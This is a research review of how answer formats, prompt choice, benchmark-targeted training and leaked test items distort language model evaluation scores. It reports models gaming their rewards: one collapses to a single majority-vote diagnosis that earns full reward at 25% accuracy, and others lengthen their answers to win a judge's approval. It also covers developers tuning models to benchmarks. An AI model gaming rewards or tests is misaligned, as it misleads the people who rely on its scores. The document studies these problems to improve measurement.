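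Wang and Heckel also tried a test with no training set, MIMIC-CDM, in which the model reads a patient's history, examination, laboratory results and imaging reports and chooses among four diagnoses. They used one solved case per diagnosis in the first stage. Gemma-3-1B rose from 21.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing, to 42.3%. MedGemma-3-4B, a medical model, rose from 69.4% to 86%, and two Qwen3 models reached about the same accuracy as doctors in an earlier study. The checker accepted only the exact name of a diagnosis in a box, so correct answers rejected for their format could account for some of the low starting scores. The models also received all the information at once, whereas a doctor must decide which tests to order.

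Without the first stage, Qwen2.5-1.5B learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses. These responses agreed with the majority and earned the full reward, but the model's accuracy was only 25%.

### Does the second stage teach only format?

Training a model on its own majority-vote answers can raise its score even if it already formats every answer correctly. Suppose that on one question, a model boxes the correct answer, 18, in 14 of 32 responses, 24 in 10, and other numbers in the remaining 8. It is right 44% of the time. Because 18 wins the vote, training makes that answer more common, and accuracy on the question moves towards 100%. Accuracy moves towards zero on questions where the most common answer is wrong. Overall, the score for a single attempt approaches the score that the original model would have got by voting over many attempts.

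This improvement seems to be more than an artifact of the test, because a model that is right more reliably is more useful. But it may not be better reasoning in the sense the original papers claimed. Wang and Heckel cite Yue and colleagues (2025), who argue that reinforcement learning mainly improves how a model samples its answers and does not add new patterns of reasoning. On that view, the second stage and the training that produced the tuned models do much the same thing.

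In *Spurious Rewards*, rewarding the majority answer for 300 steps raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 27.1 points, compared with 29.1 points from rewarding correct answers. Wang and Heckel's second stage therefore resembles the training whose effect they want to remove. If a base model catches up after similar training, this shows that the tuned models' advantage was easy to acquire, but it does not show that they had gained only familiarity with the format.

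Wang and Heckel's split-half check does not settle this, because a model that became more reliable at competition problems would also do better on the held-out half. Their test of the separate stages is more relevant. On MATH500, the second stage alone helped Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B more than the first stage alone, and the two together helped most. If the model had lacked only the answer format, one solved problem should have been enough. But this test covered only untuned models, so it does not show how much of the gap between base and tuned models the first stage would close. Measuring this would be a better test of format alone, though even training on one problem can change how a model reasons, as the 26-point gain in *Spurious Rewards* suggests.

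The preparation may also help some models more than others. Shao and colleagues tried both one-problem training and majority voting on ten models and found that, with few exceptions, neither helped models outside the Qwen family. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) links such conflicting results to how well a model already fits the task. Giving every model the same preparation could therefore favor Qwen models in a comparison between families. It is fairer for comparing a base model with models trained from it.

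### The advantage that remained

Small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning trained on solutions written by that large reasoning model, kept a consistent lead after both stages. Distillation can teach a small model methods it did not have. Wang and Heckel limited responses to 3,072 tokens, and these models tend to reason at length, so the experiment probably understates their lead. When Hochlehnert and colleagues allowed about 32,000 tokens, the distilled 7-billion-parameter model scored 94.1% on MATH500 and 39.0% on AIME 2025, where its base model scored 8.7%.

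Further reinforcement learning added little to distilled models. The distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 84.9% on MATH500, and nine versions with additional training scored between 84.1% and 87.9%. Only one of them, DeepScaleR, improved robustly across the tests. This fits the idea that much of the gain in base models comes from habits that distilled models already have, although a model that already scores about 85% also has less room to improve.

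### How far the results reach

Most of this evidence comes from Qwen2.5 models with at most 7 billion parameters, which are unusual. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning on models of up to 32 billion parameters, warns that Qwen2.5 models already follow instructions and check their own work because Alibaba used so much synthetic data in pretraining. A few steps of training may therefore bring out more in them than in other base models. Liu and colleagues found that Llama-3.2-3B gained very little from reinforcement learning until they pretrained it further on mathematics.

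It is unclear whether the effect shrinks with model size. Shao and colleagues found that smaller models benefited less from random rewards, and suggest that larger models retain more from pretraining that such rewards can bring out. Liu and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-V3-Base, the 685-billion-parameter model behind DeepSeek's first reasoning models. Without a template, it was the least likely of their models to answer a question at all, so testing it that way would badly underestimate its ability. But they did not train it, and their results give no estimate of how much of DeepSeek's own gains came from format.

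The inflated gains described here arise mainly when a paper compares a trained model with its untrained base, so they are a poor guide to the difference between two finished models. Developers of the leading models of 2026 publish scores for finished products that have already had extensive training in answering questions. In Ku's law test, changing the instructions made almost no difference to reasoning models, which suggests that such models have few points left to gain from learning where to put an answer. Wang and Heckel's method cannot yet test the most prominent uses of these models, because majority voting does not work well for computer code and they have not tried the method on agents.

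## What does it cost to match every component of a suite?

A suite score is an average, so a developer who wants to raise it noticeably has to match most of the components, either by choosing a favorable setup for each test or by training the model on the tests' formats.

### Choosing prompts for embedding models

Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (*One prompt is not enough*, 2026) measured how much prompt selection can change a ranking across a set of tasks. They studied embedding models, which turn each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Search software uses these models to find relevant documents. Many recent ones accept a short prompt along with the text, such as "Retrieve semantically similar text." MTEB, a widely used suite for embedding models, runs each task with one prompt, which the model's developer may supply.

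The researchers had three language models write prompts for 11 MTEB tasks and kept about 40 per task after removing near-duplicates. They then ran six open models, none larger than 600 million parameters, with every prompt. They ranked the models by Borda count, in which a model earns a point for each rival it beats on a task.

Any of the six models could rank first when it got its best prompt on every task and the others got their worst. This included bge-small, which ranked last with the default prompts. Only someone who controls every model's prompts, such as a person publishing a selective comparison, could arrange this.

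A developer who submits a model to MTEB controls only that model's prompts. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen report that bge-large rose from fifth place to third, overtaking e5-large, when it used its best prompt and its rivals kept their defaults. A resampling analysis in their appendix suggests a smaller effect. Over 1,000 resamples of the tasks and prompts, bge-large's average rank improved only from 4.05 to 3.90, and e5-large stayed ahead at 3.1. Resampling sometimes leaves out the best prompt, so it may understate the gain a little. The smaller bge-base and bge-small gained about one place each, while the top three models did not move with their own best prompts.

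The BGE models had unusually poor defaults. They used the same default prompt, written for searching passages, on all 11 tasks, including classifying tweets by sentiment. For most models, the published scores were already above the median across prompts. A developer with a reasonable default therefore has less to gain from searching for a better prompt, and may have unintentionally done some of that search by reporting whichever prompt worked best during development.

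### Choosing the whole setup

An evaluator can also vary the number of examples, the sampling settings and the scoring rule. In *SafetyRepro*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) did this for Qwen2.5, Mistral and Yi-1.5, three open chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On four of their five tests, they used 48 setups, combining four templates, three numbers of solved examples and four ways of getting an answer (likelihood scoring, or written responses at each of three sampling settings). The fifth test, CrowS-Pairs, allows only likelihood scoring, so it had 12 setups.

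For models A and B, let N₊ be the number of setups in which A scores higher and N₋ the number in which B does. The paper's *rank-flip rate* is then:

rank-flip rate = min(N₊, N₋) / number of setups

A rate of 0 means that one of the models never beats the other, and 50% means that the setups divide evenly. The table gives the highest rate for any pair of models, and how many of the six possible orderings of the three models occurred:

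| Test | Subject | Highest rank-flip rate | Orderings |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Common falsehoods | 47.9% | 5 |
| BBQ | Social bias | 43.8% | 4 |
| ToxiGen | Implicit hate speech | 35.4% | 5 |
| XSTest | Refusal of harmless requests | 29.2% | 6 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Stereotypes | 25.0% | 3 |

On XSTest, an evaluator could produce any of the six possible rankings of the three models, though one appeared only at a temperature of 0.7, the most random sampling setting.

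TruthfulQA had the highest instability rate overall, but its ranking was the same in all 12 setups under likelihood scoring. With written responses, the highest rate was 36.1%. The rest of the instability came from switching between the two scoring methods.

The rank-flip rate counts which model is ahead but not by how much, so two equally good models whose scores differ by a fraction of a point could also have a flip rate close to 50%. Each test had only about 295 questions, which gives a score near 80% a standard error of over two points. Some of the reversals may therefore be too small to matter. But the scores themselves often changed a lot. Qwen2.5's TruthfulQA score ranged from 14.0% to 69.3%.

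Larger models' scores varied less between setups on some tests but not on others. Li and colleagues ran a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model in four basic setups. Its XSTest scores varied by 6.8 points, versus 34.6 for the 7-billion-parameter version, but its TruthfulQA scores varied by 63.1 points, versus 49.4 for the smaller one. Yi-1.5 showed the same pattern.

They also ran the smaller Qwen2.5 model through three public evaluation packages with nominally the same settings. On TruthfulQA, it scored 46.0% in EleutherAI's harness, 61.7% in HELM and 67.7% in Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's package. On BBQ, it scored 91.0% in HELM and 68.3% in Inspect. Each package drew its own 300 questions, but sampling alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about eight points. More importantly, the packages run different tasks under the same name. On TruthfulQA, for example, EleutherAI's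 harness compares the probabilities of whole answers, while Inspect compares letters.

This model scored higher with Inspect on TruthfulQA and with HELM on BBQ. Reporting the higher score for each test would give an average of 79.4%, compared with 76.4% for HELM alone and 68.0% for Inspect alone.

### Why selected gains do not average out

Template effects largely cancel out in a large suite if nobody selects the templates. Suppose a suite has 24 components, and template effects on each are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 points. With one random template per component, the average typically moves by only 3/√24 ≈ 0.6 points.

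A developer who tries several templates on each component and reports the best one keeps the gains and discards the losses. The expected gain is 3 points multiplied by the expected maximum of that many draws from a standard normal distribution:

| Templates tried per component | Evaluation runs | Expected gain in the suite average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 0 |
| 2 | 48 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 120 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 240 | 4.6 |
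| 40 | 960 | 6.5 |

The gain would be the same for a suite of six components or a hundred, although the number of runs would change. Most of the gain comes from the first few templates.

This result depends heavily on the standard deviation. Hua and colleagues found a standard deviation of only 0.5 points for Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge when a language model marked the answers, and with that value, trying ten templates would gain only 0.8 points. The potential gain was much larger in *SafetyRepro*, where each model's best scores were 11 to 13 points above its mean scores, averaged over the four tests with 48 setups. These setups differed in more than the template, and some suited the models so badly that they lowered the means.

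The table measures gains over an average template, so a developer whose default is already better than average will gain less. If the default is 3 points better on every component, trying ten others adds less than 2 points.

Part of the gain may also come from templates that happen to suit the particular questions in the test. Suppose this effect accounts for 4 of the 9 units of variance. The published average still rises by 4.6 points, because the benchmark's questions stay the same, but only about 2.6 of those points would carry over to new questions of the same kind.

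The effects may not be independent across components either. If a model does better with one style of prompt on every component, choosing a style at random could move the whole average by about 3 points. A developer could then find a good style by searching on a single component, which would take much less compute than searching on all of them.

When someone else fixes the setup, as public leaderboards do, the developer has to change the model instead.

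### The computing cost of training

The table gives the cost, at six operations per parameter and token, of three passes over the practice sets that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used (30 million tokens of multiple choice and 200 million of mathematics). It assumes a model like Llama 2 7B, which has 7 billion parameters and saw 2 trillion tokens in pretraining:

| Training | Tokens processed | Operations | Share of pretraining |
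|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²² | 100% |
| One multiple-choice set | 90 million | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ | 0.005% |
| 24 sets of that size | 2.2 billion | 9.1 × 10¹⁹ | 0.1% |
| 24 sets the size of the mathematics set | 14.4 billion | 6.0 × 10²⁰ | 0.7% |

The share in the last column depends only on the amount of text, because the number of parameters cancels out. For Llama 3 8B, which was pretrained on 15 trillion tokens, 24 multiple-choice sets would take 0.014% of the pretraining compute. A developer would also need trial runs to find a good recipe, but even ten attempts at all 24 sets would take only about 1% of the compute used to pretrain Llama 2 7B.

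Searching for templates can take more compute than training. Running a model takes about 2 operations per parameter per token, a third of what training on the same text takes. If an average component had 5,000 questions and each took 1,000 tokens, the 216 extra runs in the ten-template search would need about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ operations, a sixth of the compute needed to train on 24 multiple-choice sets. But if the model reasoned at length and used 10,000 tokens per question, the search would need more compute than the training.

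### Data, staff and side effects

The cost of practice data depends on the test. Many benchmarks come with training questions that anyone can use. According to Hugging Face's *Leaderboards documentation*, experts with doctoral-level knowledge wrote the science questions in GPQA, while a program generated the mysteries and puzzles in MuSR. Writing new questions as hard as GPQA's would be expensive, while producing more like MuSR's would be easier. But a developer who only wants to teach the format can have a model write easier questions in the same layout, as Gamayun's developers did.

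Staff time probably costs more than computing for a small model. A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would finish training on 24 multiple-choice sets in about 63 hours. If an engineer needed three days per set to study the code, prepare the data and check the results, all 24 would take 72 working days. Three days is a guess, but there is a lot to check. Li and colleagues audited their own evaluation code and found eight errors. The most damaging one cut off the end of long prompts, so when a prompt included several solved examples, the question itself was sometimes missing. Fixing the errors changed one score by 51 points.

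Training a model for one component can lower its score on another, as it did for LLaMA-2-7B, so a developer has to retest the whole suite after every change.

The work can also go out of date. Hugging Face replaced all the components of its Open LLM Leaderboard in June 2024. *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* explains that some fine-tuning datasets had included GSM8K and TruthfulQA, and that the harness cut off GSM8K responses at a colon, which hurt models that wrote long answers. A model trained to avoid colons would have gained nothing from that habit on the new version. The new version has since closed too, and Hugging Face now lists the leaderboard as archived.

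General practice at answering questions stays useful longer, but testing conventions change too. According to the RLHF Book's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, evaluators gradually moved from prompts with solved examples to questions without them. Tülu 3's developers were still using a mix of both in the summer of 2024.

### How many formats does a suite contain?

The cost of training also depends on how many of the 24 sets a developer really needs, since several components may share a format. The second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard had six components:

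| Component | What the prompt asks for | Solved examples | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Text that follows instructions about its form | 0 | Strict check of the instructions |
| BBH | A choice among 2 to 19 options | 3 | Likelihood, normalized for length |
| MATH, hardest level | A written solution with the answer in a fixed form | 4 | Exact match |
| GPQA | A choice among 4 options | 0 | Likelihood, normalized for length |
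| MuSR | A choice among 2, 3 or 5 options after a long story | 0 | Likelihood, normalized for length |
| MMLU-Pro | A choice among 10 options | 5 | Likelihood |

GPQA and MuSR have the same number of examples and the same scoring rule, so the suite has five distinct combinations of the two. It has only three kinds of answer: text that follows instructions, a mathematical solution and a choice among options. But BBH has 24 listed subtasks and MuSR has three, so a developer who wanted to match the exact prompt of every task would have to match 31. The harness also wraps the prompts in a chat template for instruction-tuned models, so base models and chat models receive different prompts for the same task.

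The smaller counts are probably more relevant for training, because the exact test prompts added little to the MMLU gain in Zhou and colleagues' experiment. A developer could therefore get most of the gain by covering a few kinds of answer.

The leaderboard's averaging made some components more rewarding to match than others. According to Hugging Face's *Scores Normalization*, the leaderboard subtracted the score expected from guessing and rescaled the rest from 0 to 100. A five-point gain in accuracy therefore became 6.7 points on GPQA, where guessing gives 25%, and 5.6 points on MMLU-Pro, where guessing gives 10%.

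MTEB, which is still in use, shows a similar overlap. The 11 tasks in the embedding study fall into four kinds, and none puts solved examples in the prompt. The table counts the default prompts for Qwen3, e5-large and KaLM, the three models that do not use BGE's single prompt:

| Kind of task | Tasks | Distinct prompts | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 3 | 2 | Whether relevant documents rank near the top |
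| Classification | 3 | 3 | Whether a simple classifier can tell the categories apart |
| Clustering | 2 | 2 | Whether texts on the same topic end up together |
| Similarity | 3 | 1 | Whether closeness agrees with human ratings |

The 11 tasks therefore use eight prompts and four kinds of scoring.

### Can one model hold all the formats?

The prompt often shows what kind of answer a test requires, so learning one format need not interfere with another. Matching is harder when two harnesses send the same prompt but read the response differently. Suppose both end a question with "Answer:", but one reads the letter at the very next position and the other reads it from the end of a written response. A model that gives the letter immediately loses any benefit from reasoning in the second harness, while one that writes out its reasoning before the letter fails in the first. Training cannot give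 the best result in both, because the model cannot determine from the prompt which harness is running the test.

Where the prompts differ, the evidence suggests that a model can learn several formats together. Zhou and colleagues got their gain on MMLU, and Nvidia its gains in the trial for Nemotron 3 Ultra, by training on a mix of practice questions for many benchmarks. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that one multiple-choice training set worked for several tests with lettered answers, so a developer may not need a separate set for each.

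Small models may have less capacity for this, as PayPal's fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B suggests by giving unreadable answers. But that model was fine-tuned on only one task, so it is weak evidence about what happens with 24 tasks.

A direct test would train one copy of a model on every format in a suite and a separate copy on each format, then compare their scores on each component. None of these studies did so. A developer who releases a single model has to fit every format into the same weights. Studies that give every model the same preparation often avoid this problem by tuning a separate copy for each test.

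## How can a format gain be told from ability or leaked items?

A developer who matches a suite's formats can publish higher scores, but the scores alone do not show why they rose. The model may also have become more able, or its training data may have contained test items. The size of the gain does not settle the question. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on three sets of worked solutions and averaged its scores over six mathematics and science tests:

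| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| 15,000 examples, no test items | 42.47% |
| 10,000 such examples plus three copies of all six tests | 53.27% |
| 1.2 million examples, no test items | 61.18% |

The leaked questions added about 11 points. Some of that gain may be real learning, because the questions came with solutions from a larger model. The largest clean dataset added almost 19 points. In Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' experiment, practice on the test task added 9 to 22 points to older models' scores. A gain of 10 or 20 points could therefore come from leaked questions, clean training data or practice on the test task.

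### Three tests and what they leave open

An outsider can learn more by changing one thing at a time. A drop in one model's score means little, since the new version of the test may be harder for everyone. It is better to take a second, comparable model and see what happens to the first model's lead:

| Test | If the lead comes from format | If it comes from ability | If it comes from leaked items |
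|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the items, change the format | Shrinks | Stays | Mostly stays |
| Keep the format, replace the items | Stays | Stays | Shrinks |
| Train the weaker model on the format, using unrelated content | Shrinks | Stays | Stays |

Each explanation predicts a different pattern, but real results often fit more than one:

| Result | Explanations that remain |
|---|---|
| The lead survives both a new format and new items | Ability, or practice broad enough to cover both formats |
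| The lead shrinks with a new format and also with new items | Format and leaked items together, or leaked items that the model memorized in their exact layout |
| The lead shrinks only with new items | Leaked items, or practice on a narrow range of question types |
| The lead shrinks after the weaker model trains on the format | Format, or training that also taught some of the ability |

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues recast ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag as multiple choice, and newer models outperformed older ones only in that version. This is evidence against a leak only if models that had seen the items would have remembered the text of the answers.

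A model that had memorized only the answer letters would also lose its lead in cloze form, which would look like a format effect. Shuffling the options can separate the two, since the format stays the same but a memorized letter is usually wrong. The new format also has to measure the ability reasonably well. If every model scores near chance, all leads shrink, whatever their cause.

### New instructions in a familiar format

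*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) kept the format of a popular test, IFEval, and replaced its content. In IFEval, a model writes ordinary text under constraints that a short program can check, such as using a certain word at least three times. The test has only 25 kinds of constraint, and developers can train on them without seeing the test prompts. According to the paper, Nvidia's report on Nemotron-4 340B describes making training data from IFEval's list of constraints.

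The new test, IFBench, has 300 prompts and 58 new kinds of constraint, such as writing two statements for every question. It uses the same task and scoring method as IFEval. An 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, scored 81.1% on IFEval but 25.5% on IFBench. Leading models of early 2025, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50% on IFBench.

Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit to IFEval's constraints. However, they deliberately included difficult constraints in IFBench, which would lower the score of even a model that had never been trained for IFEval. Comparing models is more informative. Tülu led Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by about 6 points on IFEval but trailed it by about 6 on IFBench. Greater difficulty alone would not explain this reversal, although with 300 prompts the IFBench gap could be due to chance.

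Another of their experiments avoids the problem of difficulty by keeping the test fixed and varying the training. Many constraints contain a number, such as the maximum number of sentences. In one version, this maximum ranged from 20 to 40 in training and from 1 to 20 in the test. Models trained this way consistently scored lower on IFEval than models trained on the test's own range. Part of what they learned was evidently tied to particular numbers, even within one kind of constraint.

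Narrow practice can therefore produce a large drop on new items even if no test prompt has leaked. IFBench does not cover every kind of instruction either. *LIFT* (2026), which introduces another instruction-following test, classifies the constraints in both IFEval and IFBench as global, meaning they apply to the whole response. A model could do well on both tests and still fail to follow an instruction about a single paragraph.

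### Familiar tasks with small changes

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) uses "benchleaking" for training on a benchmark's test items and "benchmaxxing" for optimizing a model toward the benchmark without them. Benchmaxxing includes tuning to the answer format. To look for it, the study reran MaxxBench, a set of 89 programming tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark with small changes to the requirements or the starting code, such as requiring lowercase filenames. MaxxBench's creators updated the tests to match.

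| Tasks | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Kimi-K3.1-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.8% | 83.8% |
| Changed | 62.5% | 68.0% |
| Drop in points | 13.3 | 15.8 |

The study suggests that the models overfit to the original tasks, which is plausible. But the changes could also have made the tasks harder, and the experiment included no model known to be unfamiliar with DeepSWE for comparison. The two models' scores fell by amounts too similar to show that one depended more on familiarity than the other. Even if familiarity caused both drops, the scores would not show whether the models had practiced similar tasks or seen the originals.

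### Recall of hidden rules and test items

A model's output can provide more direct evidence of a leak. In Terminal-Bench 4.0, an agent carries out computer tasks, and hidden tests check the result. One task asks for a four-part harmonization in the style of a Bach chorale but gives no vocal ranges. When the researchers prompted Kimi-K3.1-Pro to list its instructions, its list included all four ranges that the hidden tests check.

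That example alone could be a good guess, since harmony textbooks give standard ranges for choir voices. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* therefore counts such cases across many tasks and compares the model with its predecessor. An automatic judge looked for rules that appeared in the hidden tests but not in the instructions:

| Situation | Kimi-K3.1-Pro | Kimi-K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Solving the task normally | 9 of 63 tasks | 1 of 63 |
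| Listing its instructions | 34 of 66 tasks | 6 of 66 |

The older model's results give a rough estimate of how often a model can guess a rule or the judge can make a mistake. The newer model may also be better at guessing, so a leak may not explain the whole difference. An earlier audit by Schaeffer and Räuker (2026), which the study set out to replicate, has stronger evidence of a leak. When they edited a task to contradict a hidden rule, Kimi K3.1 still followed the old rule. A model that was just good at guessing should have followed the new instructions.

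The clearest evidence of leaked items comes from base models that continue writing after they answer a question. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other items from the same test with their answers, although none was in its prompt. It reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval's programming problems along with their reference solutions, including a spelling mistake. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1%. Familiarity with the format could explain why a model adds more questions, but not why they match the test word for word.

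The study then calculated an "Anti-Hack" score by marking every reproduced item wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, which moved it from first to last among four models. This score is a poor estimate of ability, because the model might have solved many of those items without having seen them. The published figures also allow a calculation of ERNIE's accuracy on the items it did not reproduce:

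| Test | Items reproduced | Original score | Anti-Hack score | Accuracy on the other items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 96.3% | 100% | 3.7% | 100% |
| OpenBookQA | 85.4% | 98.6% | 14.2% | 97% |
| GSM8K | 80.1% | 91.2% | 17.2% | 86% |

The figures in the last column may be too high, because the strict matching rule can miss items that the model saw but did not copy exactly. Only six HumanEval problems are left to judge by. The leak is certain, but its effect on the scores could be anywhere from a few points to most of the total.

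New items do not always expose a leak either. Wang and colleagues trained reasoning models on half of each test's questions, with worked solutions. The models' confidence in their responses rose by a similar amount on both halves. Leaked questions may therefore teach a model something that helps with similar new ones, although the finding concerns confidence rather than accuracy.

### Practice on other topics and at earlier stages

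In *How2Everything*, Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026) had to rule out format as an explanation for their results. Their benchmark asks a model to write a procedure for a practical goal, given a list of resources and a number of steps. A language model trained as a judge checks for any mistake that would prevent someone from reaching the goal. Reinforcement learning with this judge raised three models' scores by 10 to 13 points.

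The researchers proposed two diagnostics. One is to train the model on some topics and test it on the others. If the model is mainly learning the format, practice with recipes should help about as much with legal procedures as with cooking. If the gain stays within the trained topics, format is an unlikely cause. But a gain on every topic could also come from better ability. Models often left out times, quantities or temperatures, for example, and learning to include them would improve many kinds of procedures.

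The other diagnostic is to give the same training to copies of one model saved at different points in pretraining. Chang and colleagues reason that format should be about as easy to teach to an early copy as to a late one. They applied supervised training and then reinforcement learning to copies of Olmo 3 7B. The supervised training added 3.4 to 5.4 points, with little difference between early and late copies. Reinforcement learning added 3.6 points to the copy saved 10% of the way through pretraining and 20.3 points to the fully pretrained one.

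This result alone does not rule out format as the cause of the gain. Suppose format errors cause half of a model's correct solutions to be marked wrong. An early copy that can solve 8% of the tasks would score 4%, and fixing the format would add 4 points. A late copy that can solve 40% would gain 20 points. The gain would grow almost as it did in the experiment, even though the training taught only format.

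Other results in the paper make this explanation less likely. Errors such as writing the wrong number of steps or repeating a step fell early in pretraining and then leveled off, while the benchmark score kept rising. The late copies therefore had few such errors left to fix, and they had already gone through supervised training before reinforcement learning began.

The training could still have taught the models other ways to get higher scores from the judge. Without a reward for keeping to a normal length, their answers grew to 1.3 to 1.5 times the length of the reference answers, and their scores rose a lot. The gain of 10 to 13 points comes from training with that length reward, and the models still showed an improvement when GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the answers.

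To test for memorization, Chang and colleagues also put the web pages behind some test items into the training data up to ten times. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 14.0% on items from pages it had not seen, 17.3% after one exposure and 16.5% after ten. It kept getting better at predicting the pages' text with every repetition, so memorizing them more thoroughly evidently did not help with the test. Leaking the finished test items, rather than their source pages, could have a larger effect.

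### Should a format gain count?

Even when a gain clearly comes from format, people disagree about whether a score should include it. Pyatkin and colleagues call following instructions exactly "a crucial skill", because a response must meet all of a user's requirements, not just address the topic. Software built to read a single letter or a table in a fixed layout will fail if it gets an essay.

A developer can also argue that a test underrates models that have not been prepared for it. For example, Wang and Heckel raised a Llama model's score on MATH500 from under 1% to about 40% with a short course of training. On this view, preparing a model for a test corrects a measurement error.

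However, training can push format following too far. The reinforcement learning that raised Tülu's IFBench score from 25.5% to 44.6% also lowered its score on AlpacaEval, a test of general chat responses, from 33.5 to 21.3. In one case, a trained model was given a problem about pricing flowers and a list of words to include, and it only repeated the words. Adding a reward for good answers raised the AlpacaEval score to 31.6 but lowered the IFBench score to 30%, erasing most of the gain.

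*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) takes the opposite position, that a benchmark should measure only the ability it names. It bases this on *construct validity*, the degree to which a score supports claims about what the test is supposed to measure. Its 29 expert reviewers examined 445 benchmarks and found that 21.1% required specific output formats, which can themselves be difficult to follow. The figure is approximate because pairs of reviewers assessing the same papers agreed only moderately.

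They recommend testing format skills separately, checking that the answer extractor is accurate, and letting models retry, so that a formatting failure does not count as a lack of knowledge or reasoning. Retries can recover answers lost in extraction, but they do little for a model that cannot match its chosen option to a letter. Such a model needs a different answer format or some practice with this one.

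Following a format is the ability IFEval is meant to measure, so Bean and colleagues' rule gives no reason to exclude it. Their standard also raises the question of whether IFEval's 25 kinds of constraint represent instruction following in general, and Tülu's IFBench score suggests that they do not.

Each view suits a different use of the score. A company choosing a model for automated software should count formatting failures, as long as the test uses the company's own format. For instance, a high score on lettered questions would not have predicted which models' answers PayPal's scorer could read. A researcher who claims newer models know more science should exclude format skill as far as possible.

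Someone choosing a base model to fine-tune needs to know how well it performs after training, because they will train it anyway. The same applies to safety tests of dangerous abilities, where a low score could falsely reassure people about a model that would do much better after only a little training.

Because a public leaderboard has readers of all these kinds, it could publish one score that counts unreadable answers as wrong and another that gives the model a second chance to put them in a readable form. Both scores would still include model P's advantage from practicing lettered questions.

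## Does randomizing the format remove the advantage?

A developer who has found a template that suits a model gains little from it if the evaluator tests every model on many others. The procedure is simple:

1. The evaluator defines a set of templates that ask for the same thing, such as all combinations of a few instructions, option labels and separators.
2. The evaluator draws some of them at random.
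3. Every model takes the test under every template drawn.
4. The evaluator reports each model's mean score, with the spread or the worst score.

The set of formats can be very large. *DOVE* (Habba, Arviv and colleagues, 2025) combined 13 phrasings, 6 kinds of option label, 7 separators and 6 option orders, each with and without solved examples, for a total of 6,552 prompts per question. It tested open models with up to 8 billion parameters on 7,800 questions and collected 250 million responses. Doing this on a cloud service would cost over $25,000.

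A benchmark's original prompt can favor a particular model. With the original MMLU prompts, Mistral-7B scored more than one standard deviation above its own average in 35 of 57 subjects. If those prompts were random draws from a bell curve, we would expect about 9. The subjects share a layout, so their results are not independent, but the layout evidently suited this model.

### Mean, maximum or minimum?

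The summary statistic should depend on what the score is for, according to Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*. They had GPT-3.5 paraphrase the instructions for 25 tasks, removed the faulty versions by hand, and kept roughly 200 per task. They then compared open models by their average score over the paraphrases (AvgP), their best score (MaxP), and a combination of the two:

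combined score = MaxP × (1 − (MaxP − AvgP))

The first two rows below come from their task of finding a rhyming word. The third is an invented, steadier model:

| Model | MaxP | AvgP | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Instruct-7B | 0.74 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.74 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Invented steady model | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.57 |

A company that will use the model with one fixed prompt can search for the best prompt, so the maximum is the relevant score and Falcon is a good choice. Mizrahi and colleagues recommend the average for developers presenting a new model, and the combined score for products such as chatbots that must handle many tasks and wordings.

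Comparing models by their highest score across templates can also be fairer, provided that every model gets the same search over the same templates. But which template wins is partly luck. In *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026), the prompt that most often ranked first on GSM8K did so in only about 40% of repeated evaluations with 50 questions, and usually in no more than 60% with 200. Mizrahi and colleagues therefore advise checking the chosen prompt on new questions.

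They define no score based on the lowest result across prompts, although that result matters when users write their own prompts and a failure has serious consequences. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a test by Cao and colleagues in which Llama-2-70B-chat scored 9.38% with its worst prompt, 45 points below its best.

Minimum scores tend to fall as the evaluator tries more templates, for the same reason that best-of-ten selection raises scores. A worst-case score therefore means little unless the evaluator states how many templates they tried. Percentiles don't systematically fall as templates are added. In *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024) suggest using the 5th percentile for users with no prompt-writing experience and the 95th for what an expert could achieve.

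### How many templates are enough?

If scores vary between templates with a standard deviation of σ, the mean over *n* random templates has a standard error of σ/√*n*. Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025), in *RELIABLEEVAL*, measured this variation for GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and three other leading models of the time on MMLU, GPQA Diamond and SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Of the 15 combinations of model and test, the middle one had a standard deviation of about 1.7 points and the highest about 7.1. The table shows how much uncertainty the choice of templates leaves in each case:

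| Standard deviation between templates | Standard error, 1 template | 5 templates | 20 templates | Templates needed to be within 1 point, with 90% probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 points | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 9 |
| 7.1 points | 7.1 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 138 |

Five templates are enough for a rough score in the typical case. In the sensitive case, the 90% margin is still about 5 points with five templates and 2.6 points with 20.

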